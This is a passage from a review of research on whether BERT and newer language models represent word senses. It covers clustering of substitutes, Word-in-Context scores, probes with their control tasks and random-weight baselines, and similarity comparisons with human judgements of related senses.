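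Mosolova and colleagues compared the system with a rule that puts all uses of a word in one group, whatever their meaning. On a 2013 dataset, the system scored 64.1 and the rule 61.2. On a 2010 dataset, the system scored 52.8 and the rule 64.1. Both datasets contain an unusually large share of ambiguous words, so they built another from SemCor, a collection of texts with WordNet sense labels, and kept the natural mix of words and senses. There the system scored 71.0 and the rule 73.6. No other fully unsupervised method they tested scored higher than the rule on this measure either.

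The rule of putting all uses of a word in one group is hard to beat when most of them share a sense. If nine out of ten uses have one sense and the tenth has another, the rule gets a B-cubed score of about 0.90. A system that tries to separate the tenth use risks splitting up the other nine, so it can easily score lower even if it has detected a difference in sense. On normalised mutual information, another measure, the substitute system beat the rule on the SemCor data by 32.1 to 28.1. Mosolova and colleagues distrust this measure because it can reward a system for dividing one sense into several groups. The system also loses points on both measures whenever it groups uses sensibly but differently from WordNet. The results make it hard to claim that BERT's substitutes sort ordinary text into dictionary senses, but they don't show that the substitutes carry no information about senses.

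### The same sense or a different one

The Word-in-Context task, which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced in 2019, avoids both the list of senses and the grouping. A model receives two sentences that contain the same word and has to predict whether the word has the same sense in both. For "They moored at the bank" and "The bank raised its fees", the correct answer is no.

Navigli (2026) reports in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, a survey of the field, that fine-tuned BERT scores somewhat below 70 per cent on this task, while people score about 80 per cent. Later systems have done better, including one that combined two kinds of training on labelled examples and reached 77.5 per cent. Navigli puts that 4 points above fine-tuned BERT, which would give BERT about 73.5 per cent, so its score evidently depends on the set-up.

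Fine-tuning makes these scores hard to interpret. Researchers add a component that outputs "same" or "different" and train it together with BERT on labelled pairs. This changes BERT's parameters and, unlike the original training, directly trains the model to tell senses apart. If the hidden states of "bank" separate the two senses afterwards, the labelled pairs may have produced the separation. A good score therefore shows that a modified BERT can do the task, but not how much of the ability the original had. A poor score doesn't show that the original lacked the ability either, because the training may have been too short or the examples too few.

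Such training can have a large effect. Navigli reports that a medium-sized language model fine-tuned on labelled senses chose the right definition for about 86.5 per cent of English test items, outperforming much larger models that had not been fine-tuned this way. Fine-tuning a copy of BERT with random weights on the same pairs would show how much a model can learn from the labels alone. If the copy did much worse than BERT, BERT's original training must have contributed something useful. But that could be general knowledge of grammar and topics, with the sense distinction coming from the labels.

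A model can also get many pairs right without comparing senses. It could use only the word the two sentences share. A word with many senses may be more likely to appear in pairs where its senses differ, and a model could learn this from the training pairs. Fine-tuned BERT scores above baselines that ignore the context, so it isn't relying only on the word. A model could also use only the context. If one sentence is about boats and the other about money, "different" is a good guess, whatever the word. Navigli names topical similarity as one of the superficial cues that a careful test should rule out.

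Researchers can measure this second shortcut by hiding the word in both sentences and seeing how much the score drops. With "bank" the drop might be small, because the two senses belong to different topics. It should be larger for a word like "newspaper", whose senses as an object and as a company both appear in sentences about the press. If a model did nearly as well with the word hidden, its score would mostly reflect how well it compares topics.

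### Where output tests stand now

Most of the recent tests use models that follow instructions and, unlike BERT, can directly answer a question about a word's sense. Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, gave such models a sentence, a word from it and the word's WordNet definitions, and asked for the right definition. For example, the options for "building" in "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking" included the structure, the act of constructing something, and the occupants.

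On the main test set of 4,917 items, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82.3, and ConSeC, a specialised system trained on labelled senses, scored 83.0. Always choosing the word's most frequent sense, without reading the sentence, scored 65.2. The word alone is therefore enough for about two thirds of the items, and only scores above 65.2 are evidence that a model uses context. The models also did well on a new test set, where GPT-4o scored 84.3, so it is unlikely that they had memorised the answers.

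Navigli describes an experiment that comes close to testing what models can do from context alone. Yae and colleagues replaced the target word with a made-up one and kept the original definitions as options. GPT-4, which had scored about 70 per cent on ordinary items, fell to about 56 per cent, and smaller models fell to below 40 per cent, barely above guessing. Navigli takes the drop to show that the models rely partly on what they know about familiar words and their usual senses. GPT-4's 56 per cent also shows how well a strong model can do by matching definitions to a context. This isn't necessarily cheating, since a person who met an unknown word would do the same.

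Language models are most consistently weak on rare senses. Navigli's survey finds that even very large models tend to fall back on a word's more common senses, and that better prompts reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Inspicio*, a paper from September 2026 on historical languages, also describes the strongest systems as imperfect on rare or subtle senses. The same tendency appears in translation, which can test word senses without a list of definitions because a translator often has to choose a different word for each sense. In a test built around ambiguous words, GPT-4 gave a suitable translation about 70 per cent of the time on average. Average scores on ordinary text can hide this weakness, because common senses make up most of the text.

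Meconi and colleagues also tested models on 476 items chosen because earlier specialised systems, such as ConSeC, had all failed on them. GPT-4o scored 45.6 and ConSeC 7.4. The researchers take this as evidence that the language models behave more evenly across easy and hard items, but choosing items that ConSeC had got wrong was bound to favour GPT-4o. Their test on texts from 42 domains did not have this bias, and GPT-4o also led there, by 76.8 to 56.6.

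An expert still did better than GPT-4o on 400 items, scoring 91.25% against 82.5%. A second expert judged that 25 of GPT-4o's 70 errors were serious and that the other 45 were borderline cases in which WordNet's senses are very close together. Only 2 of the first expert's 35 errors were serious. In one of its serious errors, GPT-4o was given a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street" and chose the definition of "started" that means jumping in surprise.

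All these models are much larger than BERT and were trained differently, so their scores provide no direct evidence about it, but they show how strongly results depend on a test's format. The best and worst of 20 wordings of the question differed by about 5 points on average. Shuffling the definitions lowered the smallest model's score from 56.3 to 40.4, which suggests that it often chose an option because of its position in the list.

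### What a wrong answer leaves open

The format matters even more when the model doesn't have to choose from a list. When Meconi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain a word in its own words, an expert rated 96 per cent or more of the explanations as good. This task is easier in some ways, since a good explanation need not separate the intended sense from a very similar one. But the result means that many wrong choices of definition can't be due to a complete failure to grasp the word. The format had a more extreme effect when Mosolova and colleagues asked two Llama models to sort sentences by sense. After about 300 sentences, the models tended to stop, repeat themselves or write something irrelevant, so their low scores had little to do with senses.

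BERT's mistakes with plurals raise the same issue. BERT ranked "vehicle" above the other categories for "A car is a ___", so something in it connects cars with vehicles. But for "Cars are ___" it ranked "trees" higher. Two explanations fit this output. The connection may be weaker for "cars", which is a different token with its own starting vector. Or the connection may be there, but BERT makes poor use of it in this sentence. "Cars are" is more often followed by an adjective or a verb than by a bare noun, so BERT may have been ranking nine words to which it gave very low probabilities.

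When BERT outputs that cars are trees, it isn't behaving like a competent speaker, whatever the cause. The behavioural reading therefore has to be limited to the kinds of sentence where BERT's outputs do match a competent speaker's. Such errors are much weaker evidence against the representational reading, because a later step can spoil the output even when the hidden states carry the right information.

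BERT's correct outputs also support only limited conclusions. They show that its predictions often suit the context, including the kind of thing that belongs in a gap. They are weaker evidence about word senses than one might expect from the number of studies, because the category tests mostly used unambiguous nouns, the simplest substitute method hides the word in question, and the Word-in-Context scores come from a BERT with extra training. A better test would leave "bank" visible and put the gap somewhere else, as in "The bank by the river raised its fees because it was no longer ___". If BERT gives "profitable" a higher probability than "muddy", that fits the financial sense of "bank". But "fees" alone could produce this result, so the test would also need the same sentence with "hotel" or "path" in place of "bank", to check that the word itself makes a difference.

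## Evidence from classifiers that read the hidden states

BERT's outputs can be wrong even when its hidden states contain the right information, so researchers also use probes to look for word senses in the hidden states. The simplest probes only compare distances between these states.

### Averages and neighbours

Nearest-centroid disambiguation compares a new use of a word with the average of known uses in each sense. (A centroid is an average of several lists of numbers.) For "bank", the steps are:

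1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled the sense of "bank".
2. Run BERT on each sentence and keep the hidden state of "bank".
3. Average these states separately for each sense.
4. Compute the state of "bank" in a new sentence and choose the sense whose average is closest.

The table shows four labelled examples, with made-up states of two numbers instead of 768.

| Labelled sentence | Sense | State of "bank" |
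|---|---|---|
| Moss grew on the steep bank. | slope | (6, 1) |
| The bank by the river was muddy. | slope | (2, 3) |
| The bank approved her loan. | lender | (0, 4) |
| The bank hired a new manager. | lender | (2, 6) |

The averages are (4, 2) for the slope and (1, 5) for the lender. If the state of "bank" in "The bank by the river raised its fees" is (2, 4), its distance is √((2 − 4)² + (4 − 2)²) ≈ 2.8 from the slope average and √((2 − 1)² + (4 − 5)²) ≈ 1.4 from the lender average. The lender average is closer, so the method correctly chooses the lender.

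Nearest-neighbour disambiguation skips the averaging and copies the label of the closest example. Here the closest example is "The bank by the river was muddy", at a distance of 1, so the method wrongly assigns the slope sense. Averaging helps in this case because it reduces the effect of similar wording in two sentences. Neither method changes BERT or has any parameters to train.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, applied the nearest-centroid method to the smaller version of BERT. They averaged the hidden states for each of 33,362 senses from SemCor, the collection of texts with WordNet labels, and tested the method on a standard benchmark. For words that did not occur in SemCor, the method chose the most common sense. It scored 71.1 on F1, which equals the percentage of right answers if a method answers every item. Always choosing the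 most common sense, without using context, scored 64.8, which is 6.3 points lower. The nearest-centroid method scored 70.1, only 1 point lower than with BERT, when it used hidden states from ELMo, an earlier model that combines a left-to-right network with a right-to-left one.

Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) found larger differences in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, using nearest neighbours and the larger version of BERT. They also tested ELMo and Flair, which adds information about the text on either side to a fixed word vector. The table gives the F1 scores when the method copies the label of the single closest example.

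| Source of the states | Senseval-2 | Senseval-3 | SemEval-2007, coarse senses | SemEval-2007, fine senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most frequent sense) | 54.8 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| Flair | 65.3 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 45.9 |
| ELMo | 67.6 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 52.6 |
| BERT | 76.1 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 59.8 |

Each test used the same labelled examples and the same classification method for Flair, ELMo and BERT, so the differences between their scores come from their hidden states. This is good evidence that BERT contributes something that the labels and the method do not.

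But BERT's lead over the most frequent sense depends heavily on the examples. The two Senseval tests come with their own, about 11 and 33 per sense of a word. For the SemEval scores in the table, the examples came from SemCor, which has about 7 per sense and contains different kinds of text. The lead was about 20 points on the Senseval tests, but on SemEval it fell to 11 for fine senses and less than 3 for coarse ones. Wiedemann and colleagues explain that with few examples, the closest one is more likely to be similar for some reason other than the sense, which is also what goes wrong in the made-up example about the bank by the river.

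They also plotted the hidden states for six senses of "bank" in two dimensions. BERT's states formed clearly separate clusters for some senses, whereas Flair's were scattered across the plot.

### Coarse senses, few examples and fine-tuning

WordNet's fine distinctions might explain some of the errors. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* by merging senses that belong to the same subject area. On 7,253 test items, averages of the larger BERT's hidden states scored 73.5 with WordNet's own senses and 82.8 with the merged ones. Always choosing the most frequent sense scored 64.8 and 76.2. BERT therefore made about 25 per cent fewer errors than this rule with the fine senses and about 28 per cent fewer with the merged ones. Merging senses makes the task easier but hardly changes how much the hidden states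 contribute.

BERT can also contribute more where it scores lower. With fine-grained senses, the larger BERT model scored 63.2 on verbs and 75.1 on nouns, but it beat the baseline of always choosing the most frequent sense by 13.6 points on verbs and only 7.5 on nouns. Verbs are hard partly because WordNet divides their meanings so finely. It lists 41 senses for the verb "run", twelve of which involve some kind of motion.

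To see what BERT can do under better conditions, Loureiro and colleagues built a dataset of twenty ambiguous nouns with clearly different senses and an average of 1,160 training sentences per word. They conclude that language models come close to solving some cases of this kind. Averaging the hidden states from just three labelled sentences per sense also worked well, and adding more sentences helped very little. This matters more than the high scores because three sentences can't teach a classifier much about what a word means, so most of the distinction must already be easy to find in the hidden states.

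Compared with fine-tuning, averaging made better use of small amounts of training data and was less biased towards a word's most frequent sense. Fine-tuned systems had the best results on the standard benchmark, where one reached 80.1. But the best of them also used WordNet's definitions or its links between senses, so their lead isn't due to fine-tuning alone. Averaging is the better method for studying BERT because it doesn't change the pretrained model.

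### Rare senses

Language models tend to fall back on a word's common senses when they have to choose a definition. Gessler and Schneider (2021), in *BERT Has Uncommon Sense*, tested whether the hidden states have a similar weakness. They took one use of a word, ranked other uses of the same word by the cosine similarity of their last hidden states to its own, and counted how many of the top 50 had the same sense. In the main test, they used the sense labels only to score the ranking, not for training.

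The score is the percentage of correct results up to each rank, averaged over ranks 1 to 50. The table gives the results for nouns and verbs used fewer than 500 times in the texts that BERT ranked.

| Share of the word's uses with this sense | Random order | BERT | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 11.6 | 41.6 | 82.0 |
| 25% or more | 62.4 | 81.9 | 93.9 |

Even a perfect ranking scores less than 100, because some senses have fewer than 50 uses to find. BERT's score was about 43 per cent of the way from a random ranking to a perfect one for rare senses, and about 62 per cent for the others. So its hidden states carry information about rare senses, although ranking by similarity is a less reliable way to find those senses than the others.

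One example shows why a good ranking is not always evidence that BERT represents meaning. In a sentence about taking pills, the writer was "on about 20" a day. This sense of "on" accounts for only 14 of the word's 1,728 uses in the texts, but the first four results all had it. However, the first three also contained the words "I was on", like the original sentence. Gessler and Schneider suspect that BERT's states reflected the grammar here more than the meaning.

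RoBERTa scored only 32.9 on the rare senses in the table, although it has the same architecture as BERT and learned from far more text. A little fine-tuning on broad categories of meaning raised the score to 37.9. RoBERTa's states may therefore contain information about word senses, but this information may account for less of the difference between states than it does in BERT, which would make it hard to detect by comparing whole states.

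### Where the information is

If a word's sense is only part of what a hidden state encodes, a probe might identify the sense just as well from fewer numbers. Coenen and colleagues tested this by training a matrix that converts BERT's 768 numbers into a shorter list, in which uses of a word with the same sense are closer together and uses with different senses are further apart. They compared it with a random matrix of the same shape. The table gives the accuracy of the nearest-centroid method as a percentage.

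| Length of the new list | Trained matrix | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

With 128 numbers, the trained matrix does as well as the full hidden state, which scored 71.1. The random matrix scores only 1.5 points lower, because random combinations of many numbers roughly preserve distances. Training the matrix therefore adds little unless the list of numbers is very short, so the training examples can't be the main source of the distinction. But this comparison doesn't show what BERT's own training contributed, because both matrices use hidden states from the trained BERT.

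The information also varies by layer. Coenen and colleagues found that accuracy increased with each layer. Loureiro and colleagues also found that the upper layers did better than the lower ones, but they ranked the layers differently.

Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, looked at broader categories of meaning. They used 34 classes, such as "organisation" for "Apple" in "Apple stock rises" and "food" for "Apple" in "Apple juice is healthy". For each class and layer, they trained a small neural network to decide whether a hidden state belonged to the class. F1 rose to almost 85 per cent in the upper layers. The biggest improvements came early, with a gain of 4 points from the first layer to the second, and the top two layers added little.

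When Zhao and colleagues limited how much of the sentence BERT received, most of the improvement came from the first few words on either side of the target. In "The Azande speak Zande", the nearby word "speak" was enough to show that "Zande" is a language, not a people. The best layer scored 16 points higher than a simple average of the fixed vectors for all the words in the sentence, so BERT does more than mix the words together. But these classes can merge different senses of a word. Loureiro and colleagues point out that the data mostly labels "bank" as a location, in both the river and the financial sense.

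A further experiment shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and then reused their old probes on its top layer. Their F1 fell from 83.5 to 7.2 per cent. New probes trained on the changed states scored 73.5 per cent, so most of the information was still there, but in a form that the old probes couldn't read.

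The results may also depend on the sentences used. In *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024) trained linear probes on three points inside each of BERT's layers: after attention, inside the small network that follows it, and at the layer's output. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. The probes did best in the middle and upper layers on a set of short sentences in which the ambiguous word came second, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". On longer sentences with the word in varying positions, they did very poorly on a small set and scored about the same at every layer on a large one.

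Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that findings about layers may not generalise across word positions and context lengths. That caution is sensible, but the experiment can't show that position or length caused the difference. The short set has only 58 sentences, so testing on a fifth of them uses about twelve. The small set of longer sentences has only one sentence for each sense of a word. If that sentence is in the test data, the probe has no example of the sense to learn from unless another word has the same label, so even perfect hidden states would not help it.

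Context can also move a word's hidden state towards a sense that belongs to a different part of the text. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, and joined each pair with "and". The word's last hidden state was closer to the average for the wrong sense in 2.43 per cent of cases when the sentences were separate, and in 8.23 per cent when they were joined. Adding a random sentence did not have this effect. The error rate for separate sentences is very low partly because there were only two senses to choose from, and apparently also because the averages included the test sentences themselves.

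### Whether the probe has learned the task

A probe with enough parameters and examples could learn to identify senses from almost any detailed record of the sentence. Its success would then reflect the training labels more than the way BERT organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, and defined

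selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In their main example, a probe labels parts of speech from ELMo's hidden states, choosing from 45 labels. In the control task, each word gets one random label and keeps it in every sentence. For example, "bank" might always be labelled an adverb and "river" a number. Nothing about English helps predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise the label for each word.

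A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network could memorise nearly any label for a word, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

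One objection is that a good control score may depend on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels rule this out. When a state clearly identifies a word, even a simple probe can more easily memorise a label for that word.

A control task that gives every "bank" the same random label doesn't work for word senses, because a probe can get it right without distinguishing any two uses of "bank". A better control would shuffle the real sense labels among the sentences that contain "bank". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this type of control to study a different property in larger models. It shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, so position alone cannot explain the probe's success.

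Shuffling the labels would show whether a probe does better than the frequencies of the senses alone would allow. It breaks the labels' link to both the sense of "bank" and nearby words such as "river", so it cannot show which of the two the probe relies on. Finding that out still requires sentences in which the nearby words suggest the wrong sense.

### The objection from information theory

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the idea that a probe should be simple. A probe can only underestimate the information in the hidden states, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a hidden state that encodes the answer.

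They then take the argument a step further. With Z for the sense and h for the hidden state of "bank", it goes like this:

1. BERT computes h from the sentence alone, so h cannot carry more information about Z than the sentence does.
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same h.
3. In principle, then, one could work out the whole sentence from h.
4. So h carries exactly as much information about Z as the sentence does, or I(Z; h) = I(Z; sentence).

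This result is a problem for Harding's information criterion, which measures the same quantity. Because the argument doesn't depend on what BERT learned, a copy with random weights would also meet the criterion, as long as it gave different sentences different states. To distinguish BERT from such a copy, the criterion would have to concern how easily a probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues say their result shows the need for a formal definition of ease of extraction.

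Their alternative to selectivity is to compare the hidden state with a version that keeps only the identity of the word. They call the difference the gain:

gain = H(Z | word) − H(Z | h)

If every sentence contains "bank", knowing the word doesn't help to identify its sense Z, so the gain from BERT over the word alone is I(Z; h), all the information that the hidden state h carries about the sense. For parts of speech, one study found a gain from BERT in only five of eleven languages, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech. Senses make a better test, because the identity of an ambiguous word can't settle its sense. Studies of word senses make a similar comparison with the score for always choosing a word's most frequent sense, and classifiers that read BERT's states beat that score.

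*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that random labels and random representations are equivalent as controls, so the two proposals may be more similar than they look, but they still answer different questions. Pimentel and colleagues are right that a simple probe is a poor measure of total information. But total information is nearly useless for deciding whether BERT represents senses, because a stored copy of the sentence would have just as much. Simple probes are more relevant to that question because an attention head computes its queries, keys and values as weighted sums of the numbers in a state, much as a linear probe computes its output. If a linear probe can read the sense from a state, a head in the next layer could pick it up too.

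### Untrained networks

Running the same probe on a copy of BERT with random weights tests more directly what training contributed. Studies of other properties show why this matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many comparisons.

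The study repeats the exercise with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews. A simple probe of its hidden states predicted whether the reviews were positive or negative more accurately than one would expect from a network that has learned nothing. According to the study, this result arose by chance, and a standard correction removes it. The more serious case, according to the study, is a result well above chance that a random network roughly matches.

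In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for tools that analyse language models, probes reached 94 per cent accuracy on the hidden states of a trained model and 84 per cent on those of one with random weights. Judging by the first figure alone would greatly exaggerate the effect of training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem for sparse autoencoders, which try to break hidden states down into features that people can interpret. Automatic ratings of the features' interpretability were close for trained and random models.

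Random networks can do this well because they don't erase their input. Each word still has its own starting vector, and attention with random weights mixes in the other words. A probe with enough labelled examples can learn that traces of "river" go with the slope sense of "bank" and traces of "loan" with the lender sense. In that case the probe learns the connection between words and senses from the labels, using the network's scrambled record of the words.

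As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues gave every word a random vector and averaged the vectors in each sentence. Probes did well on these averages, though noticeably worse than on BERT's upper layers. A similar test for word senses would apply the nearest-centroid method to a copy of BERT with random weights, using the same SemCor examples. If the copy scored 64.8, the same as always choosing the most frequent sense, training would account for all of the extra 6.3 points that Coenen and colleagues found, but if it scored 69, training would account for only 2.1 of them.

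### Who supplies the sense distinction

The boundaries between senses come from the labels. If SemCor separated "bank" the institution from "bank" the building, the nearest-centroid method would compute an average hidden state for each, even if BERT's hidden states for the word did not form two groups. A high score would show that the division fits the states, but not that BERT would have made the same division without the labels. Gessler and Schneider reduce this problem by ranking uses of a word without training on the labels, although the labels still determine which results count as correct.

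How much a probe contributes to its own accuracy depends on its type. Averages and distances add very little of their own, and the trained matrix improved on them only slightly. The neural networks in the study of semantic classes could learn much more from their training examples. Because they also succeeded with random vectors, their accuracy on BERT's hidden states may partly reflect that training rather than what BERT represents.

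BERT clearly contributes too. With the same examples and method, its hidden states gave much better results than Flair's and ELMo's, and three examples per sense were enough for good averages. The most reasonable conclusion is that BERT's hidden states make many differences between uses of a word easy to read, and the labels determine which of those differences count as senses.

These results concern only Harding's information criterion, in the version based on how easily a probe can extract the sense. They are not evidence that BERT uses the information, just as a perfect probe score was not evidence that the toy model with v = 0 used it.

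This worry is a practical one because of the layer these studies used. Coenen and colleagues got their best results from the last layer, and Gessler and Schneider used only that layer. But the last hidden state of "bank" can't affect BERT's predictions for any other word. The sense may be easy to read there because earlier layers computed it and used it for those predictions, or it may have played no part in them. To find out, researchers have to remove the information about sense from an earlier layer and see whether the outputs change.

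## Evidence from distances between hidden states

Nearly every probe is trained on labelled examples, so it is hard to tell how much of a sense distinction comes from BERT itself. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing a word's hidden states directly, usually by cosine similarity, without training a classifier. If the states of "bank" in two sentences about lenders are more alike than its states in a sentence about a lender and one about a river, training on labels cannot have caused the difference.

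### Self-similarity

Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between a word's hidden states in different sentences. Ethayarajh introduced the measure in 2019, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* For a word w that occurs n times, with the states x₁ to xₙ at some layer, it is

SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If "bank" has the states (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) in three sentences, the cosine similarities between pairs of states are 0.8, 0 and 0.6. The word's self-similarity is their average, about 0.47. If "hotel" has the states (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), its self-similarity is about 0.79. In word2vec, a word has the same vector in every sentence, so its self-similarity is always 1.

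Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, used self-similarity to test whether BERT treats words with one WordNet sense differently from words with several. They took 418 words of each kind from SemCor, with ten sentences for each word with one sense and three sets of ten for each word with several: one spread across its senses, one random, and one with a single sense. In the single-sense set for "room", the word always means a room in a building, while in the spread set it also means space or opportunity.

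At every layer, the words with only one sense had the highest average self-similarity. For the other words, the single-sense sets came next, then the random sets, then the spread sets. One would expect this order if the hidden states reflected the sense.

More surprisingly, BERT's hidden states for "room" vary more than those for a word like "hotel" even when "room" always means a room in a building. Garí Soler and Apidianaki conclude that BERT learned during training which words have several senses, and suggest that it did so because such words appear in more varied contexts. But if so, BERT may have learned only how varied each word's contexts are, which is the kind of explanation that Titus's Statistical Hypothesis favours.

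Repeating the test with context2vec, an older model, supports this doubt. This version used the model's vectors for the context around a word instead of its vectors for the word, and the averages came out in the same order, at 0.40, 0.38, 0.37 and 0.35. BERT's differences were clearer, but the contexts are evidently enough to produce the order.

Word frequency is another possible explanation, because common words tend to have more senses. Garí Soler and Apidianaki trained a simple classifier to distinguish words with one sense from words with several. It was right for 79 per cent of 126 test words when it used BERT's similarities, and for 77 per cent when it used only the word's frequency, a difference of two or three words. The difference was larger, 49 per cent with BERT's similarities against 41 per cent with frequency, when the classifier sorted words into four groups by number of senses.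 When Garí Soler and Apidianaki made the groups equal in frequency, self-similarity still fell as the number of senses rose, and the differences remained significant in most layers. Frequency therefore explains much, but not all, of the result.

They also tested whether BERT's hidden states reflect how easily a word's uses divide into senses. "Rock" divides easily into stone and music, whereas the senses of "book" as an object and as its contents are harder to separate. They grouped the hidden states of 56 words and calculated a silhouette score, which is high when each use is much closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. The scores had a correlation of 0.69 with how well human annotators agreed about the word, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Using substitutes written by people instead of hidden states gave a correlation of only 0.32. The 0.69 is probably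 a little too high, because the layer was chosen for doing best on those same words.

### Comparisons with human judgements

WordNet lists a word's senses but doesn't record how closely they are related. In *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020) asked 105 students to arrange the senses of words on a screen, placing related senses close together. The experiment covered 32 words. The researchers also averaged BERT's hidden states over each sense's uses in SemCor and measured the distances between the averages. The sense labels determine which uses are averaged together, but not how far apart the averages are.

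The correlation between BERT's distances and the students' was 0.57, compared with 0.06 for random arrangements. Both BERT and the students placed homonymous senses further apart than polysemous ones. For example, "table" as furniture was closer to "table" as a place setting than to "table" as rows and columns of data. The correlation was weaker, at 0.35, for words whose uses were spread more evenly over their senses.

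Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, studied polysemy more closely, using 28 nouns in short sentences they wrote. For example, "newspaper" refers to an organisation in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", an object in "The newspaper got wet from the rain", and the contents in "The newspaper wasn't very interesting". People rated how similar the word's meaning was in two sentences, and the table shows their ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The BERT figures are cosine similarities, computed from the sum of the last four layers of the larger version of BERT.

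| Pair of uses | Average human rating | Average similarity in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense of a polysemous word | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated senses | 0.17 | 0.64 |

BERT's similarities cover a much narrower range than the human ratings, but the relative positions are close. Related senses fall 78 per cent of the way from unrelated senses to the same sense in the human ratings, and 83 per cent in BERT. Over all pairs, BERT's similarities and the human ratings had a correlation of 0.69. A simple average of the word2vec vectors for each sentence reached only 0.21, so BERT's success does not come merely from averaging the words in a sentence.

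But the correlation of 0.69 depends partly on the choice of words. In an earlier, smaller study, Haber and Poesio found a correlation of only 0.21 for the smaller version of BERT, compared with 0.64 in the new study. They list several likely reasons for the increase, including better data and the addition of homonyms. A few pairs with unrelated meanings can raise a correlation considerably, even if the model ranks related meanings poorly.

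BERT has some success with related senses. Haber and Poesio compared the pattern of similarities among each word's senses in BERT with the pattern in human ratings, and the correlation averaged 0.49. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.54 with a second human measure, how acceptable people found a sentence that combined two uses. But words of the same type had more consistent patterns in the human ratings than in BERT. For "newspaper" and "magazine", the correlation between the two words' patterns was 0.89 in the ratings and 0.65 in BERT.

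Grouping each word's hidden states by similarity separated the senses well for words that can mean an animal or its meat, such as "lamb", and for words that can mean food or an event, such as "lunch". It consistently failed for words such as "milk", which can mean the drink or its container. For "newspaper", it separated the organisation from the object but split sentences about the contents between those two groups. BERT therefore distinguishes some kinds of related senses much better than others, which the average similarity of 0.84 does not show.

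### A sharper boundary in people

In *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) pre-registered their main questions and analyses before collecting the data. They wrote 812 pairs of short Spanish sentences that usually differ by one word, such as "Compró el aceite de oliva" (someone bought olive oil) and "Compró el aceite de motor" (someone bought motor oil). Native speakers rated how related the two uses of the shared ambiguous word were in each pair, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.35 for pairs with the same sense and 2.11 for pairs with different senses.

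The researchers then measured the distances between the word's hidden states in BETO, a Spanish version of BERT. At the best layer, the distances had a correlation of 0.61 with the average ratings, ignoring the minus sign that appears because larger distances go with lower ratings. The average participant's correlation with the others was 0.77, and BETO would have ranked in about the bottom 5 per cent of participants.

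BETO's distances explained 36 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The researchers' classification of senses as the same or different explained 61 per cent, and the two together explained 66 per cent. The boundary between senses is evidently sharper in people's ratings than in BETO's distances.

Predictions based on BETO's distances were also too low for same-sense pairs and too high for different-sense pairs. Rivière and colleagues found this pattern in all twelve models they tested. It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a regression based on any imperfect measure makes predictions that are too close to the average, so they tend to be too low for highly related pairs and too high for unrelated ones.

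### What else affects the distances

Cosine similarity is hard to interpret when all of a model's hidden states point in roughly the same direction. Ethayarajh found this in BERT and other models, and researchers describe the states as lying in a narrow cone. Two states such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If we add (3, 3) to both, they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96. The shared component raises the similarity even though the difference between the two states is unchanged.

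A similarity of 0.84 between two uses of "newspaper" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how similar two random words are. Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that random words were more similar in multilingual BERT than in versions trained on one language. The cone can't easily explain the order of their sentence sets, because they compared the sets within a single layer of a single model. The cone matters more when researchers compare different layers or models, because the similarity of random words varies between them.

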